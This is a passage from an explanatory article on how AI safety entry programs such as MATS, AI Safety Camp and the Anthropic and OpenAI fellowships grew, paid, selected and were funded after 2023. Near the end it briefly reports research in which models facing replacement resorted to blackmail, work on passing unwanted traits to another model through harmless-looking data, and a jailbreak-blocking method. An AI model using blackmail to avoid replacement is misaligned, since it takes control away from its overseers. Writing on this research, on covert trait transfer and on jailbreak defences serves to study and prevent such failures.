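# Professionalization of AI safety entry programs after 2023

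## From volunteer camps to salaried programs

An entry program in AI safety is a course, camp or fellowship of limited length that brings newcomers into research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some teach a syllabus for a few weeks. Others give people a research project, an adviser and enough money to live on for several months. The best-known research fellowship is MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London. Its name first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security (MATS, 2026). According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021.

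AI safety has few equivalents of the university departments that give chemistry students a supervisor, often a stipend, and eventually a degree. University posts in the subject are scarce, and many senior researchers work at nonprofits or AI companies, which do not routinely train students. The field is also small next to the number of people who want to join it. MATS had 429 applicants for its winter 2023-24 round, while *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, put the whole field at about 500 technical researchers. Of the senior researchers who advised participants that winter, 95% told MATS that time spent on one more participant would have come out of their own projects. Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp, had given the same shortage of expert time as a reason for the camp in 2018. Much of what entry programs do makes sense as a way to share a few senior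 researchers' time among many beginners, and the early programs did this in quite different ways.

### Two early forms

AI Safety Camp had no teachers and relied on beginners teaching one another. In November 2017, Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London to find people to do research with. She and a handful of volunteers then planned a research retreat over video calls. They booked a flat for 12 on Gran Canaria, but 32 people applied, so they took a whole hostel instead. They interviewed every applicant and accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. The participants proposed research topics and formed five teams around the most popular ones. After about six weeks of preparation online, they spent ten days together on the island. Teams could write to experienced researchers for advice, though many were slow to reply.

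The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per person, excluding some items that the organizers paid for themselves. It also exhausted the organizers. Most of them did not want to lead another camp soon, and some of the participants took over the next one, in Prague that October. Like the later programs, the volunteers set countable targets, which were three promising draft papers and three participants with funding or a research role within a year. They reported meeting the target for funding and roles in under a month.

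AI Safety Camp still runs, now online and part-time, and its 11th edition ran from January to April 2026. People with a project idea and some research experience apply as project leads, and the camp helps them turn the idea into a plan, then lets them pick their own team members. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11*, gives 27 projects and an expected ten hours of work a week. The organization has stayed small. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the ninth edition, in 2024, had 159 participants and a staff of two, and that year's fundraising brought in just enough to pay both staff members for one more round.

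MATS, by contrast, began with one senior researcher and a format that took little of his time. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran a trial with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as its only mentor. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) The organizers asked the discussion leaders of a reading course in Cambridge, England, to name promising participants, then interviewed the nominees. Those they chose were paid to spend ten hours a week on the trial for six weeks. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and then each wrote an explanation and expansion of an existing piece of research that Hubinger had picked, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss such work. The organizers expected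 10 to 15 such write-ups and planned to publish them over ten days in December.

The exercise taught the participants part of the literature and gave Hubinger a piece of writing to judge each of them by. Those who passed could spend two months on original research into a problem from his list. The organizers said they wanted to fill the gap between finishing a reading group and working on the problems as a job, and they hoped to run the program again if the research turned out well. They ran it again at full scale the next summer. According to MATS, that program had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley.

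### Cohorts, mentors, streams and extensions

The other fellowships take most of their vocabulary from MATS. A fellow is a participant in a research program. MATS called fellows "scholars" in its earlier years, and its pages still use both words. A cohort is the group of fellows a program admits for one run. MATS numbers its cohorts, so winter 2023-24 is 5.0 and summer 2026 is 10.0.

A mentor is an established researcher who sets or approves a fellow's project and advises on it. MATS's *Summer 2026* promises fellows at least one hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact by message. A separate staff member, the research manager, helps with planning and obstacles but does not supervise the science.

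A stream consists of a mentor or team of mentors, their fellows and their research topic. Streams vary considerably in size and format. The summer 2026 stream on agent foundations covered mathematical and philosophical work on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. By default, its fellows had an hour alone with the mentor each week and a two-hour group meeting, and mentor and fellow were to settle on a topic by the second week. The same summer, a coalition of mentors called the "megastream" opened with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and whoever had pitched a project then became its main mentor. MATS compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors, which describes the agent foundations stream better than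 the megastream.

The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, after which selected fellows continue into a paid extension, marked by adding ".1" to the cohort number. MATS reported that the extension of its winter 2023-24 cohort, 5.1, ran for four months in 2024 with 36 scholars, up from 26 in the previous extension. Extensions now last 6 to 12 months, and about 75% of fellows continue, according to MATS. Most fellows therefore stay for much of a year, and some stay longer.

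### When the marks of a profession appeared

In this field, professionalization means moving to paid participants, permanent staff, standard procedures and reported results. MATS adopted these practices at different times, several of them earlier than one would expect from its size.

MATS's 2021 trial already paid its participants, using a grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The payment has always been a stipend rather than a salary, but it originally covered ten hours of work a week and is now enough to live on. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing and meals. AI companies first became involved mainly through their researchers, and OpenAI staff were among the mentors in summer 2022. By 2026 company names appeared in the program itself. MATS listed Anthropic's Alignment Science team as a host for the summer,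 and in MATS's *Autumn 2026* the stream that corresponds to the megastream is called the "Anthropic Stream".

MATS then added permanent staff to support its fellows. In summer 2023, five coaches helped fellows with productivity, planning and careers through a service called Scholar Support. The following winter, MATS turned this service into Research Management, and it now promises every fellow a dedicated research manager. Over the same period, MATS changed from a project of a Stanford group into an independent charity with a board.

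Selection moved in several steps from personal recommendation to formal procedures. By summer 2023 MATS took open applications, and each mentor wrote questions and chose applicants by their answers. In winter 2023-24 it hired an outside company to test some applicants' programming skills. It introduced central review, with scores from a language model, only with the summer 2026 cohort.

By summer 2023, every fellow had to complete two milestones, a written research plan halfway through the program and a talk at a closing symposium. Alumni helped grade the plans against a rubric. That winter, Rocket and colleagues reported median scores of 76 out of 100 for the plans and 86 for the talks.

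MATS has published long reviews of its cohorts since at least summer 2023. The early reviews mostly reported satisfaction scores and self-assessed learning, because it was too soon to know alumni's career outcomes. MATS now includes career figures in its advertising. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, it reports that 75% of earlier alumni work in AI safety or security.

By early 2024, MATS had nearly all the features of a professional program while still admitting about sixty people at a time. Since then, it has grown and become more centrally controlled.

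### MATS at two dates

The figures below for winter 2023-24 come from Rocket and colleagues. Those for summer 2026 come from the program's pages and from MATS's May 2026 analysis of its selection process.

| | Winter 2023-24 (cohort 5.0) | Summer 2026 (cohort 10.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 429 | about 2,200 |
| Fellows | 63 | about 120 |
| Share of applicants admitted | 15% | about 5.5% |
| Mentors | 20 (23 by another count in the same retrospective) | about 100 |
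| Fellows per mentor | about 3 | about 1.2 |
| First reader of an application | the mentor | a central screen |

Applicants and mentors both grew about fivefold, but the number of fellows only doubled, far less than would be expected if mentors' time were the program's only limit, as its staff believed in 2024. Part of the explanation is probably that mentors in 2026 each gave less time. In the megastream, several mentors could share a project and some only attended meetings, so a hundred mentors may have given far fewer hours than a hundred full supervisors would. Money is the other obvious limit. Rocket and colleagues said it had kept them from admitting as many people to their winter cohort as the mentors wanted.

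The rise in applicants also needs careful interpretation, because the application became easier to start. In 2023-24 most mentors put demanding questions and tasks in the application, and staff accepted that these would put off some good candidates. In 2026 applicants began with a general form and a short screen, and chose particular streams only if they got through two rounds. This change would draw more applicants even if interest in the field had not grown. Interest probably did grow, but the table does not show how much of the rise came from that and how much from the easier first step.

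MATS has also grown by running cohorts more often, as well as by making them larger. In September 2026 it began its first autumn program, which it described as part of a shift to three fellowships a year. The program runs for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, and adds two tracks (broad research areas, each containing several streams), one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations. The next cohort starts on January 19. Together the summer, autumn and winter programs fill 34 weeks, and the extensions overlap with all of them.

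In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency for researchers who already have a substantial body of work. It lasts 6 to 24 months and has up to 30 places a year. The Residency falls outside the definition of an entry program, although its organizers name MATS alumni among its intended participants.

### The other programs

Nine other names recur in the literature on these programs. Two of them, BlueDot Impact and ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), offer training. BlueDot runs short courses, mostly online, and grew out of the Cambridge reading course that supplied the participants for the first MATS trial. ARENA is a machine-learning bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks and takes around 30 people at a time. It pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Its alumni have gone on to fellowships at MATS and two of the London programs described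 below.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), hosted by the organization Kairos, is the program most similar to AI Safety Camp. It is part-time, remote and three months long. Unlike AI Safety Camp, it has experienced mentors leading the projects. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, its largest round so far.

The rest are research fellowships. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts people into teams of three or four that work full-time and in person for 13 weeks. Each team's work centers on a paper, which it submits by the end of the program. The Pivotal Research Fellowship is also in London, and ERA is in Cambridge. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other disciplines who can apply ideas about natural and social systems to questions about AI. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley,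 ran the Astra Fellowship alongside the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort at the same rate of pay. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, funds the fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program and supplies the mentors, while Constellation manages applications and interviews.

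## Who pays for the programs, and what sponsors get

On a fixed budget, an entry program that pays higher stipends can offer fewer places. MATS explained in unusual detail how it decided on stipends in 2023. Fellows that summer received $40 an hour for eight weeks through a grant from a separate organization, AI Safety Support. MATS provided housing and offices and reimbursed travel and computing costs. It later surveyed its alumni and found that many would have participated for a lower stipend.

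Alumni in the survey would have taken part for an average minimum of $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, according to Rocket and colleagues. The average is low partly because 35% would have taken part for nothing. Among the others, it was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. For the following winter, MATS and AI Safety Support chose a stipend of $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni and was more than comparable academic mentorship programs paid.

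MATS asked some of these alumni why their figures were so low. They mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could go back to, and the housing and food the program provided. Some had expected to earn little while they moved into AI safety, which suggests that they were already committed to the field. People with a family to support or rent to pay elsewhere would probably have given higher figures, but fewer of them would have been in the program to answer.

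Rocket and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The survey reached only people who had accepted a place at the stipend on offer, so it could not show how many good candidates the old rate had already put off. The alumni also knew how useful the program had been to them, which an applicant cannot know. Rocket and colleagues reply that these caveats would apply at any level of stipend. That is true, but it is a reason to also ask people who turned down an offer or gave up halfway through the application. The survey supports a narrower claim, that most people of the kind who came at $40 would also come at $30, though about one in seven would not.

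In the same retrospective, Rocket and colleagues say they expect most of MATS's impact to come from its few most promising participants. Such people often have well-paid alternatives. In the winter cohort, 21% said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company outside alignment. A lower stipend could therefore drive away some of the people MATS most wanted, and adding places would not make up for losing them.

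Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants just below the bar as generally quite talented, and they estimate that paying $30 an hour instead of $40 let them admit about 18 more. That estimate looks a little high. A stipend budget that covers 63 people at $30 covers 47 at $40, a difference of 16, and each extra person also needed housing, a desk and part of a mentor's time. MATS had heard of one person who did not apply because of the lower rate. The true number is probably higher, since people put off by the pay have little reason to tell MATS.

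One alumnus who would have come unpaid still defended the stipend, telling MATS it was an honest signal that "this is a serious programme that expects to get serious ...". An honest signal is one that would be expensive to fake, and a program that pays well loses money on every unsuitable participant. An experienced engineer can therefore infer from good pay that the organizers expect to choose well and that the other fellows will be worth leaving a job for. If this is right, the stipend affects even people who do not need it. A survey of the lowest stipend each person would have accepted misses this effect, because respondents do not report how the program would have looked to them at a lower rate.

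### Pay and compute in 2026

MATS has since reversed the cut. It offers the cohort starting in January 2027 a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks, or $40 an hour for a 40-hour week. That matches the summer 2023 rate, although inflation has made it worth less.

The table converts the published terms to weekly amounts. It counts four weeks to a month for MATS, as MATS does, and the 4.3 weeks of a calendar month for Anthropic's monthly research budgets. The figures come from Rocket and colleagues for 2023, from MATS for summer and autumn 2026 and winter 2027, and from Anthropic's announcements of its pilot and its 2026 cohorts.

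| Program | Stated pay | Pay per week | Research budget per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | $40 an hour | $1,600 | reimbursement of costs |
| MATS, winter 2023-24 | $4,800 a month | $1,200 | reimbursement of costs |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month | $1,600 | up to $2,000, or up to $4,000 on technical tracks |
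| Anthropic Fellows, 2025 pilot | $2,100 a week | $2,100 | about $2,300 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | $3,850 a week | $3,850 | about $3,500 |

Anthropic's fellows earn about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026 and well over twice what it offers for 2027. MATS also provides free housing, meals and travel, while Anthropic's postings list benefits but not housing. These extras narrow the gap but don't close it, since they would have to be worth $2,250 a week to do so in 2027.

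Other fellowships pay amounts in between or lower. Astra, at Constellation, pays $8,400 a month, or roughly $1,940 a week (Larkin 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, plus food and travel support. Its stipend comes to about £1,150 a week, half of the £2,310 that Anthropic pays its fellows in Britain.

Anthropic pays its fellows more than MATS does, but fewer people are eligible. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS pays for a J-1 visa, the American visa for exchange visitors, if a fellow needs one. Someone without work authorization in any of the three countries may therefore be eligible for MATS but not for Anthropic's program.

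MATS is more likely to have raised pay again to compete for the strongest applicants than for its 2023 reasons. Anyone good enough for both programs could earn far more at Anthropic. The 2023 reasons would not have led to a raise, because MATS had about 18 applicants for each place in summer 2026 and plainly had enough people willing to come at the old rate. Easier access to money may also have played a part.

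The research budget has grown faster than the stipend. Most of it goes to compute, meaning the processor time and paid use of AI models that experiments require. At MATS, the stipend was larger than the compute budget in summer 2026. The weekly compute budget doubled that autumn and will double again for technical fellows in January 2027. Their maximum will then be $16,000 a month, which is two and a half times the stipend and slightly more than the roughly $15,000 at Anthropic.

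Stipends and compute for the summer 2026 cohort of about 120 fellows come to about $3.2 million if everyone uses the full budget, not including housing, offices and staff. A four-month fellowship at Anthropic costs about $67,000 in pay and another $60,000 in compute. The compute may cost Anthropic less than that when fellows spend it on experiments with Claude, its own product. By comparison, AI Safety Camp's first retreat cost about €550 per person.

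### Philanthropic money

Programs that do not belong to a company depend mainly on philanthropy, above all on Coefficient Giving, which paid for MATS's first trial under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. Its grants to these programs have become much larger. Kairos, which runs SPAR, started in mid-2024. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* describes an early grant to Kairos of $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for university AI safety groups. Two years after its founding, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years, more than fifty times the size of that early grant.

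Kairos describes this grant as one of the largest commitments Coefficient Giving has made to building up the AI safety field. Besides running SPAR, Kairos plans to use the money to broaden its range of projects and start new organizations. It had doubled its staff in six months, was hiring for ten roles, and expected to double again in the next six months. A grant this large pays for an organization that creates and supports other programs, which funders had mostly done themselves. ARENA's funding was closer to the older pattern. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a grant of £845,790 (about $1 million) in January 2025.

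One reason for large grants may be that the funders are short of staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, through grants and investments. According to the post, most of this money is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet things to fund, and a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Because the post is a job advertisement, it may overstate the need. Still, a shortage of grantmakers fits the size of the Kairos grant, because one large grant takes far less of a grantmaker's time than fifty small ones.

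If the post is right, the constraint has changed since winter 2023-24, when MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It would also mean that a few people at one foundation have a lot of influence over which programs grow. They can have this influence without choosing any research projects. Rocket and colleagues explained that MATS picks its mentors first, and that its funding for a cohort depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about those mentors. MATS also preferred to spend its money on the next cohort rather than save it for later ones, so it needed the funders' approval each time.

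The stipend does not solve the fellows' money problems either. When MATS asked its 2023-24 cohort about obstacles to a career in alignment, most obstacles had shrunk by the end of the program, but funding had become a bigger one. This is to be expected, since participants had spent several months on a project and now needed a grant or a job to continue it. The extension postpones this problem for those who get a place in it.

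### Anthropic's program

Anthropic pays for its fellows directly. It announced the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research in late 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would match with mentors in March 2025 and then work full-time for six months. Anthropic said the program was meant to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". The company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year and wanted a regular way to run them. It aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical people who were unsure how to enter the field.

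The fellows worked from shared spaces in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. They were not Anthropic employees, but they could visit its offices. They had a weekly research meeting and shared a research budget. All projects had to use open-source models or public APIs, which let any paying customer use a company's models. Anthropic wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of an AI safety paper by the end of the program.

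Since then the program has grown more than tenfold. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It shortened the fellowship from six months to four, raised weekly pay by 83% and now runs several cohorts a year. Based on the program's terms and the number of fellows, stipends and compute would total more than $20 million if fellows stayed for the full period and spent their whole budgets.

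The purpose of the Anthropic Fellows Program has also widened. In the posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, the aim was still to accelerate AI safety research, but Anthropic also had a separate posting for AI security, about using AI to defend code and infrastructure, and ran the two programs together. Later in 2026 it extended the program "across teams at Anthropic", with five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. A USC Viterbi notice, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), lists the same workstreams for January 2027, except that the economics track is now named after the Anthropic Institute and also covers policy.

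Anthropic changed the wording of its postings when it expanded the program. In the reinforcement learning posting, it states that the program as a whole exists "to foster AI research and engineering talent", with no mention of accelerating safety research. In earlier postings, Anthropic looked for people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In the new one, it looks for people motivated by making sure that AI is safe and beneficial for society, a description that could fit almost any applicant to an AI company. The safety track's separate page still describes the work as AI safety research.

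Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. The tasks come in environments, which are simulated settings that score each attempt. Fellows in the reinforcement learning workstream might build environments for safety-related tasks or study how models generalize from their training. They might also build environments that make Claude more capable in a field they know well, or improve training data. Anthropic calls some of these projects "capabilities-focused". Those projects are ordinary product development, and their link to safety is that Anthropic considers itself a careful developer.

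These projects also fit poorly with the aim of public output, which the posting still includes. A company has much more interest in publishing a paper about how models go wrong than in publishing a training environment that gives its own model an advantage.

Constellation supports Anthropic's fellows in safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those on capabilities projects. But at the time of the posting, all applicants used the same portal and Anthropic considered them for every workstream by default, so someone attracted by the safety program's reputation could end up with an offer to work on improving Claude. Anthropic said it was working to separate the applications in future rounds.

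More than 20 scientists and engineers took part in a pilot of Anthropic's STEM Fellows program earlier in 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports, based on the company's account, that the datasets and tests they produced are now used in Claude's training and Anthropic's internal science evaluations. The next round, from January to May 2027, adds fellows from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law.

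Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a four-month position in which experts evaluate, improve and apply Claude's abilities in their own fields. A philosopher, for instance, might write hard cases that call for ethical judgment. The position pays $100,000 to $167,000 in total, or roughly $6,000 to $10,000 a week. The lower end is more than one and a half times what a safety fellow earns. Much of the difference probably reflects seniority, because applicants need a completed or nearly completed PhD, or equivalent research experience.

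The two fellowships and the Anthropic Residency are not entry programs into AI safety in the sense used here. The Residency pays professors, founders and senior engineers at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for six weeks to six months. But Anthropic presents it as building on the Fellows Program, which began as a way to bring outsiders into safety research and has become a model for short-term hiring across the company.

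### OpenAI's fellowship and the question of timing

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6 as a pilot to support "independent safety and alignment research" and develop new talent. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, nearly 21 weeks, somewhat longer than Anthropic's. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support and an OpenAI mentor, but the announcement gives no amounts. They must produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Priority areas include evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and misuse in high-severity domains.

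Fellows may work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, which also receives applicants' questions. Constellation therefore handles part of the fellowships of two rival companies, in addition to running Astra.

OpenAI gives its fellows API credits and an employee to advise them, but no access to its internal systems. Fellows can therefore study OpenAI's models much as paying customers could, but they cannot inspect a model that is still in training, look at its training data or see how the company decides whether it is safe to release. OpenAI's staff do the work that needs such access, including checking whether the company's own safety procedures are adequate.

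The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) criticized the fellowship's timing and design. Hours before the announcement, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It reported that OpenAI had broken up its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than humans, and its AGI readiness team, and that it no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. A company representative who was asked for researchers working on existential safety had replied that this was not "like, a thing". Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

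The coincidence proves little. Arranging a fellowship with a partner organization, a workspace and a timetable into 2027 takes more than a few hours, so the investigation cannot have caused it. The investigation could have influenced the date of the announcement, since the reporters had been questioning OpenAI before they published.

The objection to the design of OpenAI's fellowship is stronger. OpenAI had promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years, then dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. It dissolved its AGI-readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Next Web observes that the fellowship directs researchers outside the company to safety questions and does not rebuild what OpenAI lost internally. Several months of work by outsiders without internal access cannot replace a permanent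 team that can examine unreleased models. OpenAI did not claim that it would, and a company could do both. The criticism is that OpenAI chose to offer the fellowship while cutting its internal teams.

### Other companies and governments

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and other employers take part in MATS through staff who serve as mentors. MATS offers fellows a stipend, compute and housing whether their mentor works at a large company or a small nonprofit. This is the cheapest form of sponsorship, because the employer gives only the mentor's time unless it makes a separate contribution. In return, the mentor gets several months of help with a project of their choosing. After the 2023-24 program, progress on their own projects was among the benefits mentors named most often.

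Governments mainly take part in a similar way. MATS lists UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, among the employers of its summer 2026 mentors. According to Larkin, advisers to the MATS Residency come from the companies, UK AISI and its American counterpart. UK AISI also funds safety research, but its visible role in the entry programs is to lend expertise. That expertise is worth more than its cost suggests, because a government institute that tests advanced models can offer fellows a view of them from outside the companies and can choose its questions without the companies' permission.

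### What each side gets

The most obvious gain for a company is a long look at potential employees. An ordinary interview process lasts a few days and relies on artificial tasks. In a fellowship, a mentor sees over four months how someone chooses experiments, responds to failed results and works with others. The company pays the fellow about $67,000 and makes no commitment to hire. Anthropic asks in its postings for people who would be interested in a full-time job there, and it says that over 35% of past fellows have joined the company to work on safety.

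The company also gets work on its own research priorities. Fellows choose their projects from ideas that Anthropic's mentors pitch. Some results have gone directly into its products. One fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, after seeing only a few examples of each. Anthropic says the work became a key component of its safeguards for ASL-3, one of the stricter levels in its safety policy. The STEM Fellows contribute to Claude's training, which is a more commercial use of fellows' work.

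Reputation is harder to measure. A published fellowship paper associates the sponsor with open safety research, and a fellowship lets a company point to visible spending on safety. The criticism of OpenAI's timing on April 6 had force only because people suspected it wanted this benefit. Anthropic puts compute and senior researchers' hours into its program, which suggests that it values the work and the recruits, since a company that cared only about appearances could spend less.

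Fellows get time for full-time research, a mentor with long experience of advanced models, and more compute than most universities would give a beginner. They usually do not get special access to the models themselves. The pilot limited fellows to public tools, and according to the 2026 postings for safety and reinforcement learning, fellows will still primarily use external infrastructure. Anthropic promises internal evaluation tools to its conceptual reasoning fellows, whose job is partly to improve Claude, and says that its residents will work with frontier models. The closest access therefore goes to senior people and to those who help with the product.

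### The worry about independence

A company that sponsors safety research has an interest in what the research finds, and this can affect the work even if the company censors no one. The company sets the priorities, its employees mentor the fellows and propose the projects, and many of the fellows hope to work there. A fellow who discovers that the sponsor's safeguards are weak has to decide how forcefully to report this to people who may soon offer them a job. Mentors may also never propose topics that would embarrass the sponsor.

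Regulators, journalists and courts need experts who understand advanced AI and are independent of the companies that make it. If those companies offer the best-paid way into AI safety, a growing share of people with that knowledge will have had one of them as their first employer or sponsor. This concern is stronger now that Anthropic's program includes capabilities tracks, because the same program can lead to work that makes its models more powerful.

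The companies' answer is based on how the fellowships are set up. Anthropic's safety fellows are not its employees, use mostly public tools and aim to publish, so other researchers can check and repeat their work. Anthropic says many more of its fellows have gone on to safety work at other organizations than it has hired. It also gave the need for diverse perspectives as a reason for starting the program. OpenAI calls the research it sponsors independent and says it wants work that is relevant to the wider research community. Both can fairly add that much of the practical knowledge of advanced models is inside the companies, and the people who have it will teach beginners only if they have a reason to.

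Some of the published work supports this answer. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 advanced models in simulated offices and found that models from different companies resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Another project showed that a model can pass on unwanted traits to a second model through data that looks harmless. These findings are uncomfortable for anyone who sells such models, but they are also the examples that Anthropic chose to display. Publication lets outsiders catch a bad result, but it doesn't reveal projects that no mentor proposed or findings that a fellow left out. A list of the projects that mentors turned down, with reasons, would be better evidence, and so would a count of the fellows' papers that criticize the sponsor's own practices.

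Philanthropic funding only partly reduces the problem. A MATS fellow whose stipend comes from a foundation may still spend twelve weeks on a question set by an Anthropic employee and hope for a job there afterward, so the mentor's employer can matter as much as the source of the money. A foundation that funds many programs also makes them dependent on it, since a program that loses its support has few other funders to turn to. But a foundation sells no AI models, so it has less to lose from an unwelcome result than an AI company does.

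Paying researchers to follow their own questions is the surest way to protect their independence from sponsors. The MATS Residency does this for established researchers, who, according to Larkin, receive a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year and have no preset limit on compute. Newcomers in the main MATS program still work on projects that a mentor has set or approved.

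## How applicants are screened and ranked

In winter 2023-24, when mentors still chose their own fellows, MATS admitted 15% of applicants overall, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, according to Rocket and colleagues. An applicant's chances therefore depended heavily on which mentor they applied to.

MATS's executives decided how many fellows each mentor could take, and mentors chose the fellows as they liked, mostly by applicants' responses to questions and tasks the mentors had set. The executives allocated places by estimating what one more fellow would add to each stream, up to a maximum the mentor had named. For example, a new mentor might get a first fellow after an experienced mentor got a fourth but before that mentor got an eighth. MATS said it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". Mistaken rejections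 are hard to detect because MATS can't observe how those applicants would have done in the program, whereas a weak fellow's problems show within weeks.

One mentor in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, used a much longer test. The mentor gave 30 people about five weeks of remote training, ending with a research sprint in pairs. Ten went on to the main program, mostly based on their work in the sprint. A mentor learns much more from watching someone do research for two weeks than from reading a form, but this process took up 30 people's time to fill ten places.

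The programming test that MATS bought from CodeSignal that winter covered general ability, not machine learning. MATS could afford it for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take it, and lost much of the time the test was meant to save them. Of the people they accepted, 40% had a perfect score of 600, against 15% of applicants. If both percentages refer to people who took the test, those with perfect scores were almost four times as likely to get in as the rest. The mentors could see the scores, so this partly measures how much they trusted the test. Some mentors trusted it less. One rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a near-perfect score, and said in a later survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

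Leaving the choice to mentors caused other problems. One mentor, who was friends with an applicant, built a spreadsheet of scores to avoid a conflict of interest, but found it took a lot of time for little benefit. Another got mixed messages about whether coding interviews were available, and none took place. A third asked for better coordination between streams.

### The central procedure of summer 2026

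MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 program, so many that reading the applications had become a problem in itself. UC Berkeley expects first-round reviewers to spend ten minutes on each application to its AI PhD program, according to LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). At that speed, reading every MATS application once would take about 370 hours. Applications closed on January 18, and *Applying to MATS* (2026) promised first results by the end of the month. MATS used a language model for the first reading and shortened the application so that most people could finish it in one to two hours.

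Most of the detail about this procedure comes from a working document, dated May 10, 2026, that MATS has not signed or put on its website. It almost certainly comes from inside MATS, because it draws on five cohorts of application records and mentors' private ratings. Its technical notes suggest that an AI assistant did much of the analysis. MATS's official pages support the outline, describing a process of several stages with further evaluations that depend on the track, stream and mentor. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS says that mentors rank their applicants and that a final matching uses both the mentors' and the applicants' rankings. The weights and statistics below come from the working document alone. Where its summaries contradict its tables, the tables are more reliable.

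The procedure had three stages.

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked one or more of five tracks: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also suggested which streams would suit each of the others.
2. A language model then scored the remaining applications against rubrics, which are written lists of what earns each grade. On the empirical track, MATS combined these grades into one number, the composite score, and sent roughly the top 600 people on to the streams.
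3. Those applicants chose particular streams. Each stream read its own applications, in some cases held interviews or set work tests, and drew up a ranked list. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

The model's advice about streams worked better for ruling people out than for picking them. When it advised an applicant against a stream, that stream almost never ranked them. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that only about 3% of the model's positive recommendations led to a ranking. Its success at ruling people out is less impressive than it looks, because a stream ranks only a handful of two thousand people, so almost any rejection would match the stream's choices.

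According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not write any part of an application with a language model unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS monitors for violations and may disqualify applicants it catches. In the 2026 round, applicants whose text a detection program flagged as machine-written already did worse, and the working document recommended a more explicit policy, partly for fairness.

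### The composite score

For the empirical track, MATS calculated the score in two steps. It first combined three technical grades into one for technical execution:

execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

It then added research skills and soft skills:

composite = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × execution + 0.15 × soft skills

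Relevance is a multiplier based on how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams they are interested in. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

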